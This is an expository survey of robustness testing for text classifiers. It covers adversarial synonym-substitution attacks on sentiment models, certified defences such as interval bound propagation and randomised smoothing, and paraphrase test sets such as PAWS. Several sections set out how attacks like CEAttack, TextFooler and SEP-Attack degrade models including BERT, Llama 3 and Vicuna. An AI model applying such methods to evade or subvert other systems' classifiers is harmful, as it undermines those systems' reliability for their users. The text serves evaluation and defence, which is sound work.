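In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word with one of up to eight similar words. Because the reviews are long, the median IMDB review then had 10^31 possible versions, too many to run a model on. Worst-case accuracy, the share of reviews that a model gets right in every permitted version, therefore cannot be measured directly. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and proofs give a lower bound.

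### Scoring an attack

Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 reviews right, and an attack then finds edits that flip its answer on 300 of those 920.

attack success rate = 300 / 920 = 32.6%

after-attack accuracy = (920 − 300) / 1,000 = 62.0%

The 80 reviews that the classifier got wrong from the start lower the second figure but play no part in the first. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on the unedited reviews, connects the two:

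after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. If a second classifier gets 700 of 1,000 reviews right and the attack flips 140 of those, its attack success rate is 20% and its after-attack accuracy is 56%. Compared with the first classifier, it looks more robust by attack success rate but worse by after-attack accuracy. A paper that reports only an attack success rate therefore leaves out information readers need to compare models.

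### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Each of the 300 flipped reviews has at least one version that the classifier gets wrong, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 62%. It may well be lower, because a better search might flip some of the other 620 reviews.

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) ran four word-swapping attacks on two open models, using SST-2 sentences. Their own attack, CEAttack, is designed for models that return only text. It asks the model for up to 20 guesses at the label and its confidence in each, from "highest" to "lowest", then turns the replies into a score. It keeps any synonym that lowers the score. The table shows the models' accuracy after the attacks.

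| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 87.9% |
| Self-Fool Word Sub | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| SSPAttack | 81.9% | 75.3% |
| CEAttack | 72.7% | 71.8% |

Testing with only Self-Fool Word Sub, which doesn't use feedback to improve its edits, would have shown Llama 3 losing about two points of accuracy. CEAttack lowered its accuracy by 18 points, to 72.7%. That figure is only the lowest upper bound so far, and pooling the failures from all four attacks might lower it further.

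Upper bounds can also fall long after a model's release. *SEP-Attack* (2026) presents a method for developing edits on other models and then testing them on the target. On IMDB, it succeeded close to 100% of the time against BERT, which was then about eight years old, and beat the next-best method by 53.7%.

Edits made without feedback from a model can cause errors on more texts than edits that target the words it relies on. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, tested RoBERTa on at least 100 edited versions of each text. Some edits followed fixed rules without any feedback, and others targeted the words that most affected the model's confidence. In one set of results, at the lightest level of editing, average accuracy was 71.7% with targeted edits and 90.1% with rule-based ones. But RoBERTa got every version right for 66.3% of the texts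 with targeted edits and for only 35.5% with rule-based ones. The targeted edits probably kept changing the same few words, while the rule-based ones were more varied and so more likely to include at least one that caused an error.

The upper bound also holds only if the edits preserve the gold answer. In one of Formento and colleagues' examples, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3 changed its label to negative. The edit removed "refreshingly", the word that carried the praise, so it is doubtful whether the model made a mistake.

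### Interval bound propagation

A proof has to cover every permitted version of the input at once. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each number in the network's calculation with a range that is sure to contain it.

Take the one-word review "good", which an attacker may replace with "nice" or "fine". Suppose the word vectors (a, b) are (3, 1) for "good", (2, 2) for "nice" and (2, 1) for "fine". A tiny network computes

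h₁ = 2a − b

h₂ = a + b − 2

s = h₁ − h₂ + 2

and labels the review positive if s is above zero. (It would also set h₁ or h₂ to zero if either were negative, but that doesn't happen here.)

1. Find the smallest box that contains all three vectors. Here a lies between 2 and 3, and b lies between 1 and 2.
2. Push the ranges through the first layer. h₁ is smallest when a is small and b is large, which gives 4 − 2 = 2, and largest in the opposite case, which gives 6 − 1 = 5. In the same way, h₂ lies between 1 and 3.
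3. Push the new ranges through the output. The smallest possible s is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the largest is 5 − 1 + 2 = 6.

Since s can't fall below 1, the network must label all three words positive. The actual scores are 5 for "good", 2 for "nice" and 4 for "fine".

If the final constant is 0.5 instead of 2, the scores become 3.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the label is still positive for every word. But the lower limit falls to −0.5, and the proof fails. The limit combines the smallest h₁, which requires a to be 2, with the largest h₂, which requires a to be 3, and no word can have both. A failed proof therefore does not show that the model fails. Certified accuracy, the share of reviews for which the proof succeeds, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

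In a longer review, every word gets its own box, and the same arithmetic covers all the combinations at once. Jia and colleagues derived the rules for the operations that text models need. For example, the product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their end points. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

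The slack in the ranges grows from layer to layer, so the method proves almost nothing about an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight ranges, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss over the whole box

where κ sets the weight of the proof. They also let the network adjust its word vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without this step, certified accuracy on their development data never rose above 52.2%. The next table shows their results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

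| Training | After the genetic attack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| For tight ranges | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two bounds place the third network's worst-case accuracy within a one-point range, but the second network's could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Narrowing that range would require a stronger attack or a better proof. The third network's robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 81% compared with 89% after ordinary training.

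Giving all synonyms the same vector would be simpler and would stop synonym swaps from having any effect, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would give 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary a single shared vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Randomised smoothing over synonyms

Interval bounds become too loose to be useful in deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried them on BERT and got no result for this reason. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead proves a guarantee about a vote, without using the network's internals.

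For each word, they choose a set of up to 100 similar words. They make many random versions of the review by drawing every word from its set, run the classifier on each version, and return the most common label. An attacker who swaps "good" for "nice" changes the set from which that word is drawn, but the old and new sets have many words in common. Let q be the share of words they have in common, for the synonym where this share is lowest. However the attacker combines the swaps, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

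1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … )

with one q for each word that the attacker may replace. With two labels, the proof succeeds if the correct label would keep more than half the votes after losing that much.

Suppose a review has two replaceable words, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95. The product is 0.855, so the vote can shift by at most 14.5 percentage points. If 80% of the random versions are classified as positive, at least 65.5% will still be positive after any swap, and the label is safe. If only 60% are positive, the guarantee falls to 45.5%, which is less than the majority needed to prove the label safe.

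If ten words are swapped, each with an overlap of 0.9, the vote could shift by 65 points, so even a unanimous vote would not prove that the prediction holds. Long reviews can still be certified because Ye and colleagues give every word in a chain of synonyms the same set if the chain contains no more than 100 words. The overlap is then exactly 1, and swapping one of these words for another has no effect on the vote.

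This also explains the drawback of larger sets. The table shows results for a convolutional network on IMDB with different limits on set size.

| Largest set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With sets of 1,000 words, the gap between clean and certified accuracy nearly disappears, but the randomly changed reviews lose so much meaning that the classifier gets a third of them wrong. The causal intervention paper found a similar problem in its tests of SAFER, which gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

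The method needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. A smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. An ordinary BERT in the same study had a clean accuracy of 91% and fell to 20.1% under TextFooler. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of BERT, so a user who wants it has to run the model many times per review. It is also statistical, because a sample of random versions can only estimate the vote, which leaves a small chance, such as 1%, of certifying a review wrongly.

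### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply a network's outputs can respond to its inputs. A growth bound matrix M has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input number j, and the entry must be at least as large as the steepest slope of that output with respect to that input, anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit changes each input number j by δⱼ, then

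change in output i ≤ Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

With entries of 0.5 and 2, and changes of 0.4 and 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the leading label is ahead by more than the two labels' scores can move, the prediction can't change. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the network to change its output less when the input changes. For an LSTM that reads in both directions, one pass through IMDB took 25 seconds with this method, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

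The table compares convolutional networks on IMDB. PWWS is a synonym attack that uses WordNet, and PSO takes its replacements from HowNet.

| Training | Clean | After PWWS | After the genetic attack | After PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Growth bound matrices | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |

The method mainly improves clean accuracy, which is 8.5 points higher than with interval bounds. Under two of the three attacks, the networks are almost equally accurate. The results also depend heavily on the type of network. With S4, a newer design that processes text in sequence, accuracy was only 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

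Bouri and Saoud write that their method reaches a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7% more than interval bounds. Those numbers match the LSTM's accuracy after the PSO attack (84.3% compared with 67.6%), so they give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, not the lower bound a certificate would prove. The same LSTM scored 76.8% after the PWWS attack, which rules out a guarantee of 84.3% against synonym swaps in general. The inequality above is a theorem, but for the LSTM Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction. A certificate for a whole review would also have to follow the effect of a swapped word through all the earlier steps.

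### Comparing the certified figures

The following certified accuracies on IMDB come from different lists of permitted synonyms.

| Method and source | Model | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | Convolutional | 74.2% |
| Interval bounds, rerun by Ye and colleagues | Convolutional | 79.7% |
| SAFER, Ye and colleagues | Convolutional | 81.2% |
| SAFER, Ye and colleagues | BERT | 87.4% |

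Interval bounds gained more than five points in the rerun, and the change of word list is a likely reason. The gain is several times the 1.4-point gap between interval bounds and SAFER on the same list. The causal intervention paper reports 76.45%, which is 7.2% better than the runner-up in its own comparison but far below the figure for SAFER with BERT. Certified accuracies can rank methods only when the permitted edits are the same.

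### What the certificates leave out

All the proofs above assume that the attacker replaces words one for one. A certificate for "the movie was good" might cover "the film was nice", but not "I enjoyed this film", "the movie was really good" or "the moive was good". Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work, and say that their method could in principle handle typos, although a word has many more possible misspellings than synonyms. Bouri and Saoud also list deletions as a gap in their method.

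Even a one-for-one swap falls outside the proof if the new word isn't on the synonym list. Ye and colleagues call this an out-of-list attack and suggest a fix they describe as naive, which is to add a token for unknown words to every synonym set. The gap may be considerable. Bouri and Saoud list a BERT classifier defended by SAFER at 9.5% accuracy after a TextFooler attack, though its certified accuracy in the original paper was 87.35%. Both figures can be true because SAFER's list requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between a word and its synonym, while TextFooler's default threshold is 0.5. Most of the successful swaps were therefore probably ones the proof didn't cover.

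The 9.5% figure isn't necessarily the better estimate of robustness, because TextFooler's default settings also allow swaps that change the sentiment. A short synonym list omits real synonyms, but a long one includes words that aren't synonyms, and the classifier must then give the same answer when they are swapped in. These certificates also don't cover negation or sarcasm, where the correct answer may have to change.

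### Large language models

Newer models are too large for interval bounds, and many are available only as a service. Smoothing can still be used because it needs only a model's outputs. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to GPT-3.5. They first shorten each text to its most informative words, then repeatedly keep a random selection of those and replace the rest with synonyms. A clustering step discards versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and a vote over the model's predictions for the remaining versions decides the label.

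Each text gets a certified radius, the number of words an attacker can replace without changing the vote. The average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, a set of longer news texts. The small radius on SST-2 is unsurprising, because the sentiment of a film-review sentence often depends on one or two words.

These radii depend on a quantity γ, between 0 and 1, which stands for how stable the predictions are when synonyms fill the gaps. In a two-label task, the proof requires

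p − γ × Δ > 0.5

where p is the share of votes for the winning label and Δ is the chance that a random selection keeps at least one of the attacker's words. Suppose a text has ten words, each selection keeps three, and p is 0.95. With γ at 1, the radius is one word. With γ at 0.5, it is four. A radius is therefore only as trustworthy as the value of γ behind it.

The proof also assumes that replacing the attacker's word gives the same text as replacing the original word would have. But each replacement is a synonym of the word it replaces, and a synonym of the attacker's word may differ from a synonym of the original. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover an edit that changes which words are kept.

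Wang, Jin and colleagues also attacked Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with their defence in place. TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of the SST-2 sentences that the model had classified correctly, and DeepWordBug, which makes small spelling changes, succeeded on 31.2%. Clean accuracy was 91.0%, so accuracy after the attacks was about 53% and 63% respectively.

These models are all old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the Llama 3 and Mistral models that Formento and colleagues attacked came out in the first half of 2024. Results for newer models are mostly for milder changes. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models released between September 2024 and December 2025, including gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Each model classified 100 IMDB reviews under 24 settings, which combined two wordings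 of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two levels of randomness in the output, and three noise conditions (no noise, tabs or similar characters in place of spaces, or a random string at each end).

Average accuracy was between 95% and 97% for every model. The share of reviews on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 settings ranged from 81% to 94%. If each setting had produced errors independently at the same rate, only 33% to 54% of reviews would have received the same answer in all 24, so the errors were concentrated on a minority of reviews. Some of the inconsistent answers may differ only in format, because the test ignored only capitalization and surrounding spaces when comparing outputs.

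These sentiment results do not cover leading commercial models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left them out because of the cost, Romanou and colleagues tested them on other tasks, and Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy used unedited product reviews.

Aspect-based sentiment is harder than judging a whole review because the model has to identify the opinion of one particular thing. In "The food was great but the service was slow", the answer is positive for the food and negative for the service. The ARTS test sets edit such sentences, for example by reversing the opinion of something other than the aspect being tested. *GHI* (2026) lists an accuracy of 74.97% for DeBERTa on the restaurant reviews in ARTS and 67.71% on the laptop reviews. The test is hard for a model of that kind, but DeBERTa dates from 2020 and is far smaller than today's general models, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best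 current models would do.

### Can the test still separate models?

Clean accuracy on IMDB no longer separates strong models, at least in small samples. With 100 reviews, the standard error at 96% accuracy is about two percentage points, so differences between scores of 95% and 97% could be due to chance. A larger sample would reduce that error, but not the effect of disputed gold labels.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become robust as a result of mastering a task, so measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis. The high consistency on IMDB supports this for the light changes they tested, but the argument doesn't extend to adversarial edits, which they explicitly exclude. Bouri and Saoud compared BERT classifiers with and without defences on IMDB and found that clean accuracy ranged only from 87.8% to 93.5%, while accuracy after TextFooler attacks ranged from 9.5% to 90.6%.

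Sentiment data can still separate models under attack, but the size of the difference depends on the attack. In tests by Formento and colleagues, Llama 3 was 8.7 points ahead of Mistral after TextHoaxer but only 0.9 points ahead after CEAttack. A tester who had used only TextHoaxer would have concluded that Llama 3 was clearly more robust.

IMDB has also been public since 2011, so a recent model may have seen the test reviews and their labels in training. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the models were consistent across so many settings. But the 24 settings changed the prompt and the characters around the review, not its words, so a model that had memorised a review could recognise it in all of them.

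## Paraphrase: when the task is to judge sameness of meaning

Replacing a word in a film review with a synonym that slightly shifts the meaning will rarely change the review's sentiment label. In paraphrase identification, the model has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, so a similar edit to one of them can change the correct answer from "yes" to "no".

### Editing one sentence or both

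Take two questions about renting a car, whose gold answer is yes.

| Edit | First question | Second question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | What does it cost to rent a car? | How much is it to rent a car? | yes |
| Typo on one side | What does it cost to rnet a car? | How much is it to rent a car? | yes |
| Synonym on one side | What does it cost to hire a car? | How much is it to rent a car? | yes |
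| New word on one side | What does it cost to rent a van? | How much is it to rent a car? | no |
| New word on both sides | What does it cost to rent a van? | How much is it to rent a van? | yes |

Replacing "car" with "van" changes a question's meaning, but it changes the gold answer only if "car" stays in the other question. A filter that required each sentence to keep its meaning would remove the last row, even though that row is a fair test of robustness.

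Editing only one sentence of a pair can expose both fickle and obstinate failures. In an example from Chen and colleagues, BERT correctly labelled "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" a duplicate of "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question made BERT switch to "non-duplicate". Changing "difference" to "sameness" should also have made it switch, but BERT kept the "duplicate" label and its confidence rose from 92% to 98%.

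Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, tested the effect of changing both sentences in a pair. In paraphrases, they replaced a shared word with the same new word in both sentences. A language model proposed words that fitted both sentences, and a beam search selected the most damaging ones. After one pair about the "purpose" of "life" was changed to be about the "measure" of "value", BERT no longer classified it as a paraphrase. For non-paraphrases, they inserted the same words into two unrelated questions. The table shows BERT's accuracy on 1,000 pairs per dataset, half of them paraphrases. The last column shows the accuracy of a BERT model also trained on such edits.

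| Pairs | Original | Edited | Edited, after training on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, paraphrases | 89.0% | 33.4% | 53.0% |
| QQP, non-paraphrases | 99.6% | 14.8% | 79.0% |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 94.0% | 45.6% | 81.0% |
| MRPC, non-paraphrases | 100.0% | 2.0% | 93.0% |

Some of these apparent failures are errors in the intended labels. Shi and Huang showed workers 100 edited QQP pairs that BERT had got wrong, and the majority agreed with the intended label on 79% of them, compared with 92% for original pairs. BERT failed on about 76% of the edited QQP pairs overall, so by the workers' judgement it was wrong on about 60%, still ten times its error rate on the original pairs.

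### Filters that do the same task as the model

In a paraphrase test, unlike a sentiment test, the meaning filter has the same task as the model under test. Suppose a tester rewrites sentence a as a′ and wants to know whether the gold answer for the pair (a, b) still holds. It does if a and a′ are paraphrases, and a program that checks this is a paraphrase detector. A detector reliable enough to check the test would be a better paraphrase model than the one under test. The judge's instructions in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* require each version to entail the other, which is close to a textbook definition of paraphrase.

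Such detectors make many mistakes on adversarial text. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that find objects in images from a written request, and labelled 310 pairs of original and rewritten requests by hand. When the open model Qwen3-32B was prompted simply to judge whether the two requests were paraphrases, it accepted 96% of the valid rewrites, but 52% of the rewrites it accepted were invalid. More detailed instructions and two extra filters cut the invalid share to 33%, but also led to 15% of the valid rewrites being rejected. The standard was strict, since a rewrite also had to keep the original's capitalisation and final punctuation.

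The choice of judge matters too. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found that whether a small change of meaning passes a fixed similarity threshold can depend greatly on the judge, even among models from one company. Studies of reworded questions have the same weakness. One example is *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), in which the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

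In the extreme case, a model filters its own test inputs. Suppose it accepts (a, b) as paraphrases, accepts (a, a′) as well, and rejects (a′, b). These answers contradict one another, so at least one is wrong, but they don't show which one. The test therefore measures only the model's consistency. Measuring correctness requires independent labels. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) had at least three graduate students label each of 500 question pairs, to rule out biases that language-model judges share. The students' judgements broadly matched the models', but the pairs were ordinary rewordings, on which a judge is less likely to fail than on edits from an adversarial search.

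### Swapped order and chains of paraphrases

Consistency is worth measuring because doing so requires no gold answers. Whether two sentences mean the same thing doesn't depend on their order, so a model's answer shouldn't either. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, reversed the order and found that BERT's answer changed for 3.7% of pairs in QQP and 8.5% in MRPC. Whenever the answer changed, one of the two answers must have been wrong, so BERT's error rate on MRPC, averaged over both orders, is at least 4.2%.

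BERT reads the two sentences as one sequence, which may lead it to treat them differently. Training on both orders halved the number of changed answers on QQP but didn't eliminate them. *Striking a Balance* (2022) instead adds a penalty to the training loss when the two orders produce different outputs. People are much more consistent than models when the order changes, according to *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021). Language models can also be inconsistent when judging contradiction. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), 49 of 495 judgements that one mathematical sentence contradicts another changed when the sentences were swapped.

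However, a model can pass this test without being good at judging paraphrases. A program that ignores word order and compares only which words and word pairs two sentences contain never changed its answer, but it scored 65% on QQP, where BERT scored 90%.

An even simpler check is to pair a sentence with itself. BERT trained on QQP judged that 2.4% of such pairs differed in meaning. Adding identical pairs to the training data removed the problem, so the original data probably contained too few of them.

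Chains of paraphrases allow a further check. If a matches b, then a should match c exactly when b does. If a doesn't match b and b doesn't match c, a may or may not match c. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) reports both order and chain checks on models that judge entailment, with fewer violations in chains than in reversed pairs.

The chain rule is strictly valid only if "same meaning" is exact. Small differences between near-paraphrases can add up, much as the chains of near-synonyms in the work of Jia and colleagues led from "good" to "terrible". A broken chain of three sentences is therefore good evidence of an error, but a broken chain of twenty may not be.

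### PAWS

In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and only 20% of these are non-paraphrases. A model trained on QQP can therefore do well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to expose this shortcut. Its 108,463 pairs, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", are based on sentences from Quora and Wikipedia.

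1. **Word swapping.** A program labels each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then refills each position with a word or name of the same type from the same sentence, and a language model scores the results. The best new sentence is kept if it is nearly as probable as the original. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
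2. **Back-translation.** A translation system turns a sentence into German and back, with five candidates at each stage, which gives up to 25 new versions. The program keeps those that use nearly the same words as the original, and favours some change in word order. This step covers only the Wikipedia sentences, because the system translated Quora questions badly.
3. **Correction.** People read each swapped sentence without seeing its source and accept, repair or reject it. They rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones.
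4. **Labelling.** Five people judge whether each pair is a paraphrase. For the swapped pairs, only those on which at least four agreed went into the experiments.
5. **Recombination.** The chain rule supplies labels for new pairs. If a swapped sentence differs in meaning from its source, for example, it also differs from a back-translation that matches the source.

Back-translation balances the labels. People judged 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases, compared with 5% of the back-translated pairs. Without the back-translated pairs, a model could have learned to label a pair a non-paraphrase whenever the word order changed.

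Zhang and colleagues trained several models on QQP, then trained them again with 11,988 PAWS pairs from Quora added. The table shows accuracy on QQP and on the 677 PAWS pairs from Quora that they held back for testing.

| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM (reads each sentence in both directions) | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
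| Decomposable attention (matches words across sentences) | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN (compares sequences of words) | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so a program that always answers yes would score about 31%, and one that always answers no would score about 69%. Before the extra training on PAWS data, BERT scored only slightly above 31%. Decomposable attention scored below 69% even after that training. Only DIIN and BERT clearly learned to use word order, and BERT's accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%.

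For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had professionals translate 4,000 of the Wikipedia pairs into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and kept the English labels. A multilingual BERT trained on PAWS in all seven languages scored 93.8% in English, 90.8% in French and 83.1% in Japanese. Part of the gap may come from the translations, because the translators saw each sentence on its own and could write the same name as "Slovak" in one half of a German pair and "Slowake" in the other.

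### Missing a change and reacting to none

The typo tests in CheckList measured excessive sensitivity, since the right answer stayed the same after the edit. PAWS mainly measures excessive stability, where a model treats two sentences as equivalent even though a swap has changed the meaning. Training a model to ignore small differences can therefore help with typos and synonyms but make it miss real changes in meaning.

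In 2022, Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in their paraphrase data as in entailment. The table shows how often synonym and antonym attacks on BERT succeeded, so lower is better in every column.

| Training | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms | MRPC, synonyms | MRPC, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 44.9% | 8.2% | 67.8% |
| With random synonym swaps | 4.8% | 50.1% | 3.2% | 77.2% |
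| Balanced (synonyms close, antonyms far) | 15.7% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 45.2% |

A tester who used only synonyms would rank the second method first, although it is the worst of the three on antonyms. This weakness doesn't show in ordinary accuracy, which was between 90.7% and 90.9% on QQP for all three. The trade-off also depends on the model and method. A2T, a form of adversarial training, lowered both of BERT's rates on QQP but raised RoBERTa's antonym rate slightly, from 40.5% to 42.4%.

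Training on PAWS alone carries the opposite risk. Zhang and colleagues left some pairs of identical sentences in the training data because a model trained without them would give such pairs low similarity scores. PAWS also contains few paraphrases with different vocabulary. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) provides pairs that have the same meaning but share as few words as possible.

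### PARAPHRASUS and language models

In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) first observed that language models did only slightly better than chance on PAWS-X, far below small models trained on PAWS, yet their answers on other sentence pairs looked more sensible. They therefore assembled ten test sets in three groups, one with both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, one with only non-paraphrases, and one with only paraphrases.

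They compared XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT trained on PAWS, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had no such training. They prompted Llama 3 to judge whether two sentences were "paraphrases" or, in another version of the prompt, "semantically equivalent". The table gives error rates for seven of the ten sets, and the overall figure weights the three groups equally.

| Test set | Share of paraphrases | XLM-R | Llama 3, "paraphrases" | Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" |
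|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 44% | 15.2% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| MRPC | 67% | 33.4% | 23.6% | 45.9% |
| STS-H (very similar pairs) | 32% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| STS (less similar pairs) | 0% | 46.6% | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| SICK (less related pairs) | 0% | 37.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| TRUE (from linguists' guidelines) | 100% | 31.4% | 9.0% | 34.7% |
| SIMP (simplified news) | 100% | 5.3% | 14.7% | 47.3% |
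| Overall, all ten sets | | 27.5% | 20.9% | 27.9% |

XLM-R was the best on PAWS-X but among the worst overall. It labelled nearly half of the less similar STS pairs as paraphrases, perhaps because all its training pairs shared most of their words. Replacing a quarter of its negative examples with random pairs lowered the overall error only to 26.3%. Michail and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation.

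Most of Llama 3's errors on PAWS were due to excessive stability. With the "paraphrases" prompt, it accepted 79% of the PAWS training pairs, although only 44% of the training pairs are paraphrases. The stricter wording lowered the acceptance rate to 59%, but it also made Llama 3 reject about a third of the paraphrases in TRUE. Both kinds of error can occur under every wording. Llama 3 rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl" with all three prompts that Michail and colleagues tried without worked examples.

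On STS-H, a program that always answered no would have an error rate of 32%, lower than that of any system in the comparison. These systems were therefore poor at distinguishing very similar sentences from equivalent ones.

Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and Michail and colleagues ran it in a compressed form, so its scores are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform. More recently, *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on scoring sign-language translation, used PAWS-X to measure how often a score ranks a true paraphrase above a pair whose meaning has changed. Guessing would give 50%. BLEU, which counts shared words, averaged 61% over seven languages, while a question-answering score built with the open model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 83%, ranging from 79% in Korean to 88% in English. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models.

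### When people disagree

Part of the error in these tests comes from the labels. For STS-H, a specialist in semantics and a student independently labelled 338 pairs that earlier raters had judged nearly or completely equivalent. They disagreed on 56, which gives a kappa of 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They resolved all but 13 of these by discussion, and the remaining 13 were labelled non-paraphrases by default. Both also rejected some pairs that the earlier raters had given the top score for equivalence.

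Even PAWS, with its five raters, has disputed labels. It marks "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902" as different in meaning. Llama 3 called them equivalent under all three prompts. Michail and colleagues suspect an annotation error, though they concede that a very strict reader could defend the label. The label seems literally correct, because the second sentence makes "wz. 1902" the owner of the inventory, but a reader who knows that it is a type of gun would probably correct the sentence mentally and judge the two equivalent. In PAWS-X, the best model got 32 of the 2,000 test items wrong in all seven languages, and Yang and colleagues found most of these hard or highly ambiguous, with some plainly mislabelled.

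Zhang and colleagues avoided many such disputes by leaving out swapped pairs with low agreement. In one such pair, the first question asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the two centuries. Three of the five raters called these different questions. Leaving out such pairs makes the labels more dependable, but a PAWS score then shows little about how a model handles borderline cases.

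The right label can also depend on the purpose. Chen and colleagues (2020) note that one published definition requires different wording, so identical sentences aren't paraphrases. If a website looks for earlier answers to a user's question, a broader question that includes the user's might be a useful match, even though the two aren't equivalent. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) asks models to identify the type of change, such as an omitted word or a different word form, rather than just answer yes or no.

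### Detecting altered content

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) used a one-way definition that is easier to apply. A paraphrase or translation is faulty if the source doesn't entail it. If the source is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and ..." is faulty, but "it is cold" is acceptable because it adds nothing. Three annotators agreed closely on this, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.90 for English and 0.88 for Swedish.

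Each test item had a source sentence and two versions of it, one of them faulty. Most of the faults were deliberate changes, such as a different number, name or date, an antonym, or an added negation. The model had to pick out the faulty version, which is easier than judging a single version. The test had 119 paraphrase items in each language and 100 items for each of four translation directions between English and French or German.

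On English paraphrases, Llama 3 70B had an average F1 of 0.86 over six prompts, with scores ranging from 0.69 to 0.94. The lowest came from a prompt that asked for a "hallucination" without defining the word, and the highest from one that asked which version "supports" the source. A much smaller model trained to judge entailment scored 0.90 in English and 0.92 in Swedish, where it beat every language model under every prompt. The task's definition of hallucination helps explain these results, because it makes the task one of judging entailment.

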